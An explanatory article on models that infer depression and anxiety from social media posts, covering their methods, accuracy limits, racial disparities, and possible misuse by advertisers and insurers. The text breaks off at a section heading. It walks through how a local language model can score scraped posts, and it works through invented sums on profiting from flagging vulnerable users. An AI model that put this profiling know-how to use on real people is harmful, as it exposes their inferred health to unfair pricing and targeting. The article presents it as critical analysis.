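# Misuse of Models That Infer Mental Health from Social Media Posts: Advertising, Profiling, Surveillance and Insurance

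## How does a model get from social media posts to a judgement about someone's mental health?

A mental-health inference model is a computer program that estimates a person's depression, anxiety or other emotional state from their writing, usually social media posts such as Facebook updates, tweets and Reddit comments. It usually produces a depression score, which estimates either the probability that the writer is depressed or the writer's score on a standard questionnaire. Computer scientists and psychologists have built such models since the early 2010s, mostly to find people whom doctors miss. *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records* (Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues, 2018) cites figures showing that between 7 and 26 per cent of people in the United States experience depression each year, and that only 13 to 49 per cent of those get even minimally adequate treatment.

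Advertisers, insurers, employers and governments could all use the same mental health score. Researchers showing that they can compute the score, a company offering it for sale and an insurer acting on it are separate events, but public discussion often conflates them. This section explains how models compute the score.

### From posts to a flag

The process starts with text tied to an account, which researchers have collected in very different ways. De Choudhury, Gamon and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting Depression via Social Media*, paid online workers 90 cents to answer questionnaires and invited them to share their public Twitter usernames. Eichstaedt and colleagues asked patients in a hospital emergency department for access to their Facebook history and medical records. Gulino and Petrucci (2026), in *Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models*, wrote a scraper,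 a program that copies web pages automatically and without anyone's agreement, and used it to gather 469,692 posts from four Reddit forums about mental health.

A model that learns from examples also needs a label for each writer in the training set, such as whether they are depressed or how severely. The easiest label to collect is a self-declared diagnosis, which researchers find by searching for users who announce one. A questionnaire takes more work, because people have to fill it in. The PHQ-9 covers nine symptoms, including low mood, poor sleep and thoughts of being better off dead. The Beck Depression Inventory, now in a version called the BDI-II, has 21 items scored from 0 to 3, so totals run from 0 to 63. In the older version, which *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) reproduces, the sadness item runs from "I do not feel sad" to "I am so sad and unhappy that I can't stand it". The hardest label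 to obtain is a diagnosis in a medical record, but Eichstaedt and colleagues point out that a depression code may only reflect a patient's own report of past illness. Models that learn from easily collected labels can do badly on clinically diagnosed patients, as De Choudhury (2025) recounts in *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes*.

In the older approach, researchers next turn each person's posts into features, measurable quantities such as the share of words that are "I" or "me", the share that come from a list of sadness words, or the share of posts written at night. A classifier then learns a weight for each feature from the labelled examples and combines the weighted features into a score. In the newer approach, researchers give the posts and a written instruction to a large language model, the kind of general text system behind chatbots. *Large Language Models in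 Mental Health* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) traces this shift across 92 studies. Some of those teams now also use language models to produce the labels.

To turn a model's scores into judgements, someone has to pick a threshold, the value above which a person counts as depressed. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity, the share of affected people whom the tool flags, but reduces specificity, the share of unaffected people whom it leaves unflagged. Researchers often avoid this choice by reporting the AUC, the chance that the model scores a random affected person above a random unaffected one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Anyone who wants to act on the scores still needs a threshold, and the right one depends on how much harm a mistake would do and to whom. Eichstaedt and colleagues suggest a threshold with high sensitivity if the next step is a proper assessment.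 De Choudhury and colleagues had to choose a cut-off at an earlier stage, when they turned questionnaire totals into labels. They used 22 because the customary cut-off of 16 on their questionnaire wrongly marks many people as depressed.

### One set of posts, two scores

Take an invented user who writes four posts in a week:

- "Awake until four again. I am so tired of this."
- "My sister cried through the whole film last night."
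- "Cancelled on my friends again. I don't even miss them."
- "The new bike lights finally arrived and they are very bright."

Suppose a word-count classifier uses three lists: first-person singular words, sadness words and words for bodily complaints. Of the 40 words in the posts, four are on the first-person list (10 per cent), two are on the sadness list ("cried" and "miss", 5 per cent) and one is on the complaints list ("tired", 2.5 per cent). The weights, also invented, are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2 per percentage point, and the sum starts at −3 because most people in the training data were not depressed. The sum is then −3 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 = −0.5. The usual formula for turning a sum *s* into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−s), gives 0.38. The classifier would flag the user at a threshold of 0.3 but not at 0.5.

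Both sadness matches are mistakes, because the sister did the crying and the user denies missing anyone. Without those matches, the score drops to 0.18.

A language model that fills in the BDI-II item by item might give 2 points for changes in sleep, 1 for tiredness, 2 for loss of interest in other people, and 0 for crying, because the person crying is someone else. "I don't even miss them", which the word counter scored as sadness, now counts as withdrawal, probably closer to a human reader's interpretation. The total is 5 out of 63, well inside the BDI-II's lowest band of 0 to 13.

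That total, however, counts a symptom as absent when no post bears on it, which is the case for 18 of the 21 items. Manduru and Domeniconi (2026) argue in *From Relevant Posts to Attributable Spans* that missing evidence is different from a missing symptom, and they score only the items for which a user's posts offer some support. Under that rule, the same user scores 5 points out of a possible 9.

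### From Twitter to emergency rooms

The 2013 Twitter study set the pattern for much later work. De Choudhury and colleagues, then all at Microsoft Research, began with 1,583 online workers and after several rounds of exclusion had 476 Twitter users, 171 of whom scored as depressed. They collected a year of tweets for each person, more than two million in all. For the depressed group, this was the year before the reported onset. From these tweets they computed 188 features covering how often and at what hour people posted, who replied to whom, how emotional the vocabulary was, and whether names of antidepressants came up. The depressed group posted 38 per cent less than the others and used first-person pronouns 68 per cent more. The best classifier was right about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for a rule that labelled everybody "not depressed". Its precision, the share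 of people it flagged who were in the depressed group, was 74 per cent.

The study already described a possible application that could give each user an "MDD risk score" (for major depressive disorder) and, when the score passed a threshold, warn the person or suggest professional help.

Five years later, Eichstaedt and colleagues identified depression from medical records instead of questionnaires. Over 26 months they approached 11,224 emergency patients at one urban academic hospital; 2,903 agreed to share their records and social media, and 1,175 of those were able to log in to Facebook. Of these, 114 had both a recorded diagnosis of depression and at least 500 words of updates from before that diagnosis. The researchers matched each of them with five random patients without a depression diagnosis, to imitate how common depression is in the general population, and had 683 people after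 one exclusion. They used only what the patients had written before the date of first diagnosis, and for the comparison patients before the same date. A classifier using word frequencies, two-word phrases and 200 automatically extracted topics reached an AUC of 0.69, roughly what screening questionnaires achieve against medical records. In a smaller group of 307 patients who had posted regularly, the AUC was 0.72 using the last six months before diagnosis and 0.62, only modestly better than chance, using a window that ended three months before diagnosis.

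In that study, the language of the posts provided nearly all of the predictive power. Time of posting was barely better than chance (AUC 0.54), and adding age, sex or race to the language model did not improve it. Someone who has only a person's text can therefore infer depression nearly as well as someone who has the whole profile. The depressed patients also wrote more than the others, by a median of 1,424 words a year, whereas the depressed Twitter users had posted less. A marker found on one platform and in one group of people may therefore point the other way in another.

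Social media posts can also help predict conditions other than depression. *Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts* covers 999 consenting patients and 21 broad categories of illness. For 18 of the 21, Facebook language improved on predictions from demographic data alone, and it was especially predictive of diabetes, anxiety, depression and psychoses.

These studies each used their own data, but teams in the eRisk competition all work from the same collections of users' posts. The competition runs every year as part of the European evaluation conference CLEF, and teams try to detect depression, anorexia or problem gambling from the posts. It began in 2017, and *eRisk 2026* (2026) marks its tenth edition. From 2019 the organisers also set a task harder than yes-or-no detection, in which Reddit users completed the Beck inventory and teams had to predict each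 person's 21 answers from that person's posts. These collections are small (20 users in 2019, 70 in 2020), but researchers test most of the newer methods on them.

The competition has since moved to conversation. In 2025 teams sent chatbots to talk with twelve simulated people and estimate how depressed each was. *DS@GT at eRisk 2025* (2025) describes one team's chatbot, which was instructed to be empathetic and to ask no direct questions about depression. Although the people were simulated, the exercise shows that a system can try to estimate someone's questionnaire score without ever showing them the questionnaire.

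### General models that fill in the form

Until recently, building a good classifier required labelled data, which was hard to get. Eichstaedt and colleagues could not share their linked records because these count as protected health information. *Mental Health Disorder Detection Beyond Social Media* (Puspo, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 text collections from clinics, student essays, therapy chats and similar sources, many of which were closed or available only under agreement.

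Ravenda, Bahrainian and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs effective psychological assessors?*, showed a way around this. A small program converts every post by a user, and every answer option on the BDI-II, into a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. For each item, the system selects the posts nearest to the answer options and gives them, along with the item, to a general language model, which returns a score from 0 to 3. The system then adds up the 21 scores and looks up the severity band. The language models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and the downloadable Qwen 2.5, none of them trained for the task. On the 20 users from 2019, the best versions put 55 per cent in the correct one of four severity bands, compared with 45 per cent for the best earlier system.

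Having a model work through a questionnaire seems to make its positive judgements more reliable. When Ravenda and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to sort users in an older eRisk collection into depressed and not depressed, only 32 per cent of those it flagged belonged to the depressed group. When the same model went through the PHQ-9 item by item, that share rose to 69 per cent, but it found 45 per cent of the depressed users instead of 74. The cut-offs that convert a total score into a severity band also matter. eRisk had used those of the older Beck inventory, and when the team switched to the BDI-II's own, the share of users in the 2020 data that one version placed in the correct band rose from 33 to 50 per cent, with no change in the item scores.

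Later work has refined this method. In October 2025, *Navigating through the hidden embedding space* added a technique for adjusting a language model's internal signals separately for each item. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Words Are the Voice of the Mind*, have a language model write a psychological profile of the user from the whole posting history, then answer the BDI-II as that user would. They also count indirect evidence, such as life events or changed habits, in posts that name no symptom. Their method placed 52 per cent of the 2021 users in the right band with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 45 per cent with an open model of eight billion parameters, small enough to run on a single workstation graphics card. The best older system, which relied on extra hand annotation, had reached 51 per cent.

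These systems still make mistakes. Manduru and Domeniconi used Gemma 3, a freely downloadable Google model, and found that it had treated a clinic worker's remark about violent children as a sign of the worker's own agitation, and a line about sin in a theological discussion as a sign that the writer felt punished. They added a second check to catch such cases. How reliable the resulting scores are for a single person is a separate question.

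Small teams can now infer mental health from social media posts, which is the important change for misuse. Gulino and Petrucci, two researchers at a university in Rome, gave a locally run copy of Gemma 3 a prompt of a few lines that listed eight emotions and asked which of them applied to a post. They then weighted the answers into a severity index, with suicidal intent counting three times as much as sadness. Against human annotations, the model scored 0.75 on F1, a measure that combines precision and sensitivity, compared with 0.80 for the best specially trained model. They then ran it on their entire collection of scraped posts. A marketing firm or a police department with one competent programmer could do the same without a clinical partner or a labelled dataset. Because the model runs on the user's own machine, no AI company would be in a position to notice.

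### From a research score to another use

An individual inference is a score attached to one identifiable person. A population-level estimate is a figure for a group or an area that does not reveal any one person's state. De Choudhury, Counts and Horvitz (2013), in *Social Media as a Measurement Tool of Depression in Populations*, proposed using Twitter posts for population-level estimates, as a finer-grained and much larger complement to health surveys. However, the data behind a group estimate can also contain information about individuals. Gulino and Petrucci report that about 43 per cent of posts in the depression forum fell in the severe range, against 3 per cent in the anxiety forum. To get those percentages they had to score each post, and each score can be linked to the account that posted it.

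Both kinds of figure are inferred data, meaning information worked out from other data rather than disclosed by the person. The user with the bike lights never told anyone they were depressed, and may not be. Xu and colleagues say that the psychological profile their system writes should count as "sensitive derived data". Eichstaedt similarly warned in a Stanford HAI policy brief, *AI-Enabled Depression Prediction Using Social Media* (2021), that an algorithm can turn quasi-public posts into protected health information. He also remarked that companies already marketed to people based on their online behaviour, and asked why public health should not use such methods too.

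Repurposing means using a model or its scores for a purpose its makers did not build it for, or one the people concerned did not agree to. De Choudhury's Twitter users, for example, consented to anonymous, automated analysis for research. Repurposing takes no new engineering, because the output is always a number next to an account name. A clinic might use that number to offer someone an appointment, and an insurer might use it to ask for a higher premium. The insurer might move the threshold, but that only means editing one value.

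Linking a score to a known person can take effort. Reddit users mostly write under pseudonyms, so a score for a Reddit account does not by itself identify the person behind it. A social network that holds its users' real names and contact details already has that link. An outside company has to find the right account for each customer or applicant before it can use a score.

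## How reliable is the score for one person?

Developers usually report how often a mental-health inference model is right across a test collection. But the chance that someone it flags is actually depressed depends on both the model and how common depression is among the people it screens. If few of them are depressed, a model with impressive test results can still be wrong about most of the people it flags.

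### What a flag means

The base rate is the share of the screened population who have the condition. Suppose a tool screens 10,000 adults, 10 per cent of whom are depressed. With a sensitivity of 80 per cent, it flags 800 of the 1,000 depressed people. With a specificity of 85 per cent, it leaves 7,650 of the other 9,000 unflagged and wrongly flags 1,350.

| | Depressed | Not depressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
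| Flagged | 800 | 1,350 | 2,150 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 7,650 | 7,850 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Of the 2,150 people the tool flags, 800 are depressed. That is a precision of 37 per cent, so nearly two in three flagged people are not depressed. The tool classifies 84.5 per cent of the people it screens correctly, but a rule that called nobody depressed would classify 90 per cent correctly.

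For a sensitivity *s*, a specificity *c* and a base rate *b*, precision is *sb* / (*sb* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*)). False alarms come only from unaffected people, so precision falls as the condition gets rarer. The same tool would have a precision of 84 per cent in a group where half the people are depressed, 57 per cent where a fifth are, 22 per cent where 5 per cent are and 10 per cent where 2 per cent are. The 2013 Twitter study had a base rate of 36 per cent, so its precision of 74 per cent would have been lower among ordinary Twitter users.

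The AUC does not change with the base rate, because it compares one affected person with one unaffected person however many there are of each. That makes it useful for comparing tools, but not for deciding how far to trust a flag. The invented example, with 80 per cent sensitivity and 85 per cent specificity, is generous. If the scores of depressed and non-depressed people each follow a bell curve with the same spread, its AUC is about 0.91, while the Facebook model that Eichstaedt and colleagues tested against hospital records reached 0.69. On the same assumption and at the same specificity, a tool with an AUC of 0.69 would find only about 37 per cent of the depressed people, and its precision would be about 21 per cent.

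### From 93 per cent to 42 per cent

Researchers often build datasets with equal numbers of affected and unaffected cases, which raises the precision they report. Utsa (2026), in *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features*, describes a simple classifier with 13 features that detects anxiety with 93 per cent precision, 86 per cent sensitivity and 94 per cent specificity. The data are 286,994 Reddit posts, half from anxiety forums such as r/Anxiety and half from general forums such as r/AskReddit. Utsa put each anxiety author's posts in only one of the training, validation and test sets, so that the classifier could not score well by recognising a writer from the training set. The test set had 42,645 posts, slightly under half of them from the anxiety forums.

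If those error rates held in a population where 5 per cent of people are anxious, then in every 10,000 people the classifier would flag 430 of the 500 who are anxious and 585 of the 9,500 who are not. About 42 per cent of the people it flagged would be anxious. Utsa argues that the method's high precision keeps false alarms low and so makes it suitable for large-scale screening, but the 93 per cent precision applies only where about half the posts come from anxious people.

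Even 42 per cent is probably too high, partly because the classifier scores single posts and a person writes many of them. At a false-alarm rate of 6 per cent per post, someone with ten ordinary posts would have a 47 per cent chance of at least one flag if the errors were independent. A sensible operator would combine a person's posts instead. Utsa tried averaging each writer's first three and got almost the same precision. However, the general-forum posts came without consistent user names, so each "user" in that comparison group was a set of posts by different people.

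The other reason is that Utsa labelled a post as anxious if it appeared in an anxiety forum. The feature with the most weight was the share of first-person words, and a version that used only those words performed nearly as well as the full classifier (an F1 of 87 per cent against 89). Hiding words such as "anxious" and "panic" lowered the score by less than one point, which Utsa takes as evidence that the classifier detects a psychological pattern rather than particular words. But people who ask a support forum for help write "I" a lot because they are describing their own problems, and people asking a question on r/AskReddit have less reason to, so the classifier may have learned to recognise requests for help. Utsa also compared the features with clinical interviews of 35 people, and nine of twelve pointed in the same direction as on Reddit. However, those interviews came with a depression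 questionnaire, and the comparison did not test whether the classifier could identify the distressed interviewees.

### When the label is not the illness

*Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media* (Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2019) tested how well classifiers trained on labels that are easy to collect identify real patients with schizophrenia. The team trained four classifiers on word frequencies and psychological word lists. Three used posts from Twitter users whom the team had labelled by methods common in earlier research, along with posts from matched Twitter users for comparison. The fourth used posts from patients whom clinicians had diagnosed and volunteers whom they had found healthy. The team then tested all four on the same 29 people, 20 patients and 9 healthy volunteers, whose posts had not been used in training.

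| What the model learned from | People with that label | AUC on similar data | AUC on the 29 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a schizophrenia charity on Twitter | 861 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Announcing a schizophrenia diagnosis on Twitter | 412 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Announcing a diagnosis that psychiatrists judged genuine | 153 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Clinical diagnosis | 68 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The classifier that looked best on its own data did worst on the patients. Its AUC of 0.20 was far below chance, meaning it usually scored a healthy person above a patient. It found 2 of the 20 patients and flagged 5 of the 9 healthy volunteers. Judging by its word weights, it had learned to associate "mental", "health" and "illness" with schizophrenia, probably because a charity's followers include carers, clinicians and campaigners. It therefore flagged a healthy volunteer who used such words in passing. It had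 also learned to treat swearing as a sign against the illness, so it missed a patient who swore often. The classifier trained on psychiatrist-checked announcements missed another patient, who posted mostly about travel and hobbies.

With only 29 people, a different result for one healthy volunteer changes the specificity by 11 points. The platform also changed along with the label. The first three classifiers learned from tweets, while 99 per cent of the posts from patients and volunteers came from Facebook. Ernala and colleagues found the language of the two sources similar overall, but their check was coarse, and some of the drop in performance may be due to the change of platform. The classifier trained on patients also had the advantage of learning from people recruited by the same study. Still, platform alone does not easily explain the ranking, because the three Twitter-trained classifiers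 faced the same change and did better the closer their labels came to a clinician's judgement. De Choudhury, a co-author, later blamed "over-zealous attention to scaling machine learning models at all costs" for gaps of this kind.

### Moving a model to another platform

A published model may also perform worse when a company runs it on its own users' posts, if the platform differs from the one it was trained on. Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020), in *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, trained classifiers to detect depression in individual users and tested them across several platforms. Performance dropped substantially when a classifier moved from one platform to another. They also found differences between the groups that can help a classifier tell them apart without reflecting depression. They warned that these unreliable confounding factors may lead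 researchers to overestimate how well their models work.

Newer models show the same loss. In *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, Pall and Yadav (2026) trained four language models, smaller and of an older type than today's chatbots, on 35,556 posts labeled normal, depression, anxiety or stress. The models reached AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99 on held-out posts from the same collection. Their AUCs fell to between 0.60 and 0.61 on tweets and to between 0.64 and 0.70 on Reddit comments, even though two of the models had earlier been trained on data that included some from the same Reddit collection. In 14 of 16 comparisons, the ten words that most influenced a model's decisions on one platform shared none with the top ten on the other.

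The models also became overconfident on tweets. On their own data, their stated confidence differed from the share of correct answers by about 6 percentage points on average. On tweets, the gap was 50 points or more, and the models were right less than half the time, so they must have been close to certain about many wrong answers. Someone who saw only the probability next to an account name could not have known it was unreliable.

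Some of this drop comes from the test. Neither the Reddit nor the Twitter collection had mental-health labels, so Pall and Yadav converted emotion labels, counting sadness as depression, fear as anxiety and anger as stress. A sad comment is weak evidence of depression, so a model that didn't label it as depression might have been right. The texts were also shorter, averaging 14 words on Reddit and 19 on Twitter, compared with 118 in the home collection. The drop therefore reflects changes in both the platform and the meaning of the labels, although a commercial user could easily face both at once.

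Pall and Yadav found that rescaling each model's probabilities for the new platform removed 88 per cent of the confidence error but did not make the models any better at telling people's posts apart. Training each model further on labelled posts from the new platform, 625 from Reddit or 286 from Twitter, raised the AUC by an average of 0.22. A social network is therefore better placed to fix a model trained on another platform than an outside buyer that has no labelled posts to check it against, because the network holds its users' posts and can pay people to label some of them.

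Basing a model's decisions on symptoms may also help. In *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires* (2022), models that had to rely on the nine PHQ-9 symptoms transferred between datasets better than a standard model that could use any pattern in the text. The questionnaire-filling systems of 2025 and 2026 go further by using a general language model to answer the items, without training it on any one platform's labelled users. These systems still depend on finding the right posts. Manduru and Domeniconi used human annotations to check the posts that three earlier retrieval methods had selected as evidence of symptoms. Only about one in ten of those posts contained such evidence, and their own method raised that to about one in six.

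### Whose language the model has learned

Accuracy can also differ sharply between groups of people on the same platform. In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) examined whether depression shows up the same way in the Facebook posts of Black and White Americans. They recruited 2,179 English speakers who had shared their posts and completed the PHQ-9. The analysis compared 868 of them, half Black and half White, matched on age and sex, according to the medical news site Healio (2024).

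The team trained one model on each group's language and tested both models on both groups. The figures below are correlations between predicted and reported depression, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. They come from the models that used words, phrases and topics.

| Model trained on | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| White participants' posts | 0.39 | 0.13 |
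| Black participants' posts | 0.20 | 0.13 |

A correlation of 0.39 accounts for about 15 per cent of the variation in people's scores, and one of 0.13 accounts for less than 2 per cent. Training on Black participants' posts did not help. When Rai and colleagues used numerical representations from BERT, a language model released in 2018, instead of word counts, the correlation for a model trained and tested on Black participants was 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero.

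Many depression models, like Utsa's anxiety classifier, give a lot of weight to first-person pronouns. Black participants tended to use "I" more overall, according to Penn Today, the news site of the University of Pennsylvania, where Rai works. Such a model could give Black users higher scores because of their writing style, though the correlations alone do not show how often that would happen.

Rai and colleagues suggested that depression may not show in Black people's language, or may show in markers the study did not examine. Two replies in the same journal disputed this explanation. De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, argues that Facebook is a public setting where people who expect prejudice have good reason to keep quiet, and that private conversations or newer models might reveal more. Wang (2024), in *Large language models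 for depression prediction*, objects that the study used BERT without adapting it to the task. Wang also notes that the model trained on Black participants did better on White participants than on Black participants, which, in Wang's view, neither of Rai and colleagues' suggestions explains.

The oddity fits the first suggestion better than Wang allows. If Black users' public posts contain little trace of depression, any model will do badly on them, including one trained on them, and the weak signal it learns may work better on posts where the signal is stronger. De Freitas's account predicts the same pattern. Whatever the cause, someone who applied these models to public Facebook posts would get scores with some information about White users and almost none about Black users.

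### What private messages reveal

The models in all these studies may simply have had too little to read. Public posts are brief and guarded, and some people post less when they feel low. In *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026) gave models much richer material, teenagers' private Instagram messages.

The participants came from a larger study of depression and suicide risk among 12- to 18-year-olds in primary care clinics in the United States. They completed eight questionnaires, and some downloaded their Instagram message archives and donated them to the researchers. Eighty had both usable messages and scores. Their archives held about 2.4 million messages, and the participants had written less than a third of them. Software removed names and other identifying details, and no researcher read the raw messages. The team ran everything inside a secure system so that nothing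 went to an outside AI company.

The eight questionnaires cover bad experiences with peers, discussion of mental health, discrimination, support from friends, problematic use of social media, sleep, comparing oneself with others, and belonging. None measures depression itself, but most relate to mental health, and several cover feelings that an advertiser or insurer might want to estimate.

Ten freely downloadable reasoning models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, predicted each participant's answers using only messages from the 30 days that the questionnaires covered. The researchers took the median of five attempts. They compared four ways of supplying the evidence: raw messages, the model's structured notes on selected conversations, messages retrieved using the questionnaire's wording, and messages retrieved using everyday phrasings of each item. For an item on sleep, an everyday phrasing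 might be that someone had gone to bed but was still awake at a certain hour. Notes and everyday phrasings both improved the results on most questionnaires.

The table gives the results for retrieval with everyday phrasings, averaged over the ten models. Closeness is 100 per cent when the predicted score equals the reported one and falls as the gap between them grows. The third column shows how often the predicted score fell in the correct band, out of four. The correlation shows whether the models gave higher scores to participants who reported higher ones. In the last column, a figure below 1 means the predictions varied less than the reported scores.

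| Questionnaire topic | Closeness | Right band | Correlation | Spread of predictions relative to real scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad experiences with peers | 92% | 90% | 0.27 | 1.10 |
| Talk about mental health | 82% | 51% | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Discrimination | 87% | 61% | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Support from friends | 69% | 26% | −0.22 | 0.58 |
| Problematic use of social media | 74% | 36% | −0.23 | 0.55 |
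| Sleep disturbance | 74% | 30% | 0.05 | 0.74 |
| Comparing oneself with others | 83% | 51% | −0.14 | 0.45 |
| Belonging | 76% | 31% | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The models did best on the first three topics, which concern things that happen in messages, such as being blocked, talking about self-harm or receiving a slur, but even there the correlations were modest. On the other five topics, which depend more on how a person feels about events, the correlations were close to zero or negative. For example, teenagers whom the models rated as better supported by their friends tended, if anything, to report slightly less support.

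Closeness hides this failure because a guess near the middle of the scale is never very far from anyone's score. Suppose five people score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 on a scale from 0 to 60, and a model gives all of them 30. The average error is 12 points, so closeness is 80 per cent, yet the predictions don't distinguish the best-off person from the worst-off. The real models did something similar on the questionnaire about comparing oneself with others. Their predictions had less than half the spread of the real scores and correlated negatively with them, but closeness was still 83 per cent.

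Results from the eRisk competition have the same weakness, because Ding and colleagues took their main measures from the evaluation that Ravenda and colleagues used there. The other figure from that work, 55 per cent of users placed in the right severity band, is based on 20 people, so the best versions put nine of them in the wrong band.

To see where the predictions went wrong, the team examined 204 reasoning traces, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Half came from predictions with small errors and half from predictions with large ones. Two annotators developed a coding scheme and applied it sentence by sentence to 40 traces. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, proposed codes for the other 164, and a person checked each one. The annotators sorted the evidence the models cited into 33 types, and the most common was everyday chat.

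In the accurate traces, the models kept track of who had done what to whom. One model counted the racial remarks aimed at the participant and left out a remark about someone else's sexuality. In a less accurate trace, a model combined messages about friends' suicidal thoughts with the participant's own and predicted 3.5 on the scale for talk about mental health, but the participant had reported 0.

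On topics that depend on feelings, the models found relevant messages but misjudged them. One found friends offering help and listening to worries, and predicted a support score of 3.8 for a participant who had reported 0. In another case, a model dismissed several supportive exchanges and predicted 0 for someone who had reported 3.2. Affectionate emojis led a model to give the highest possible belonging score, 7, to a participant who had reported 2. Missing evidence also caused errors. A model that found no message linking anxiety to social media gave 0 for problematic use, but the participant had reported 3.33 out of 4. Manduru and Domeniconi warn against assuming that people don't have a problem because they don't mention it.

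Ding and colleagues conclude that better models and better search cannot fill the gap, because a message can show that a friend offered support but not whether the participant felt supported. Consistent with this, retrieval with everyday phrasings improved predictions on most questionnaires but worsened them for support from friends. However, the conclusion goes somewhat further than the experiment. A cue can help to predict a feeling without establishing it, as the Facebook language in the hospital study helped to predict a diagnosis. The ten models followed instructions and were not trained on other teenagers' answers, from which a classifier might have learned that, for example, frequent offers of help go with feeling unsupported. They were also open models that could run inside the secure system, and they could not use images or videos. The sample was small and included many teenagers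 at high risk, so differences between them may have been harder to detect than in a mixed population.

The finding is still discouraging for anyone who uses an unmodified general language model. Such a model can write a fluent account of a teenager's state of mind, cite real messages in support and misjudge what the teenager feels.

### What a weak score is worth

A doctor could not use the hypothetical tool at the start of this section to diagnose anyone, because most of the people it flags are not depressed. But an advertiser or insurer does not need a diagnosis and can use a difference in risk. Flagged adults are 3.7 times as likely to be depressed as adults in general (37 per cent against 10 per cent). The rate among unflagged adults is 2.5 per cent.

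Suppose that showing an advertisement costs £1 per person and that each depressed person who sees it brings in £5 on average, while nobody else buys. Showing it to all 10,000 adults costs £10,000 and brings in £5,000. Showing it only to the 2,150 flagged people costs £2,150 and brings in £4,000. The tool turns a £5,000 loss into a £1,850 profit, even though 1,350 of the people it flags are not depressed, and each of those mistakes costs the advertiser £1.

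An insurer could use the same group in its pricing. If a depressed customer costs £1,000 a year more in claims than other customers, the average flagged person costs £372 more and the average unflagged person about £25 more. An insurer that charged every flagged customer an extra £372 would cover the group's extra claims. The 1,350 flagged customers without depression would pay more even though they are no more likely than anyone else to make those claims, and the insurer would have little reason to find out who they were. These sums are invented and do not show that any insurer or advertiser works this way.

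Much weaker tools keep some of this value. A tool with the AUC of the Facebook model, at the same specificity, would flag about 1,720 people. Only about 370 of them would be depressed, but that share is still twice the rate in the population. At an AUC of 0.60, roughly what Pall and Yadav's models achieved on tweets, the people flagged would be about 1.6 times as likely to be depressed as the population. The advantage disappears when the score does no better than chance for the people it is applied to, as happened with most of the feelings in the Instagram study. It reverses when the score ranks people in the wrong direction, as the charity-follower classifier's did.

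An advertiser can find out whether a score is profitable without knowing anyone's diagnosis, by comparing sales in the flagged and unflagged groups, and can drop the score if it isn't. An insurer could compare claims in the same way, but would have to wait longer. Neither comparison shows how many people are wrongly flagged. At an AUC of 0.69, nearly four in five of the people flagged are flagged wrongly, and the score can still be profitable.

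## Have advertisers used inferred emotional states to target people?

Nobody appears to have publicly identified a campaign in which an advertiser targeted people because a model had classified them as depressed or distressed, although advertisers have a motive to use even an unreliable depression score. Most of the evidence concerns Facebook and consists of a leaked document from 2017, a former employee's allegations and a few internal messages. It shows that Facebook staff studied the moods of young users with advertisers in mind. Whether the company sold advertising on that basis is still disputed.

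### From a post to an advertisement

Emotional targeting means choosing who sees an advertisement, or when, based on their estimated emotional state. An advertising company collects signals such as posts, deleted photos, searches and the hours someone is online, and a model uses them to estimate that person's state. The company then either puts the person in an audience segment, a named group that advertisers can ask for, or marks a moment, such as the hours after a run of unhappy posts. When the person next opens the app, advertisers' software bids in an automatic auction to show them an advertisement, and can bid more if the segment or moment suits the product.

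The invented user who posted about being awake until four might be put in a segment called "poor sleep", and a seller of herbal sleep remedies could pay extra to advertise to that segment.

Large platforms can also do without audience segments. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ranks the bids in its auctions partly by how likely each person is to do what the advertiser wants. Suppose the remedy seller will pay £20 per sale and sets no audience. If the system estimates that the average user has a 0.1 per cent chance of buying, an advertising slot for that user is worth 2p to the seller. For someone who is often online at 4 a.m. and lingers on videos about tiredness, the estimate might be 0.4 per cent, which makes the slot worth 8p. Against a rival bid worth 5p, the seller loses the first slot and wins the second. More of the seller's budget therefore goes to sleepless people, some of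 them depressed, although nobody asked to target them and the system has no label for them.

A company can therefore truthfully say that it offers no way to target depressed people while its system does something close to that. Labelled segments are also much easier to investigate because they have names, prices and customers, whereas a prediction of who will buy exists only as numbers inside a model. Even the company's own staff may not know which patterns the model uses.

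Outside researchers have found that Facebook's ad delivery system sorts people by sex and race. In *Discrimination through Optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) bought job advertisements on Facebook with identical audience settings. The advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90 per cent male, and those for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85 per cent female. Testing for sorting by mood would be much harder, because auditors would need to know which viewers were depressed, and Facebook does not report that to advertisers. In *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), language models guessed private attributes such as education and employment, but not depression, from the advertisements that 891 people had seen. The guesses were more accurate than census figures alone would allow, so the advertisements people see reveal something about them.

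Some publishers openly sell a milder product. Starting in 2018, *The New York Times* let advertisers place ads beside articles that a model predicted would make readers feel a chosen emotion. The model estimates an article's emotional effect and does not score individual readers.

### The 2017 document

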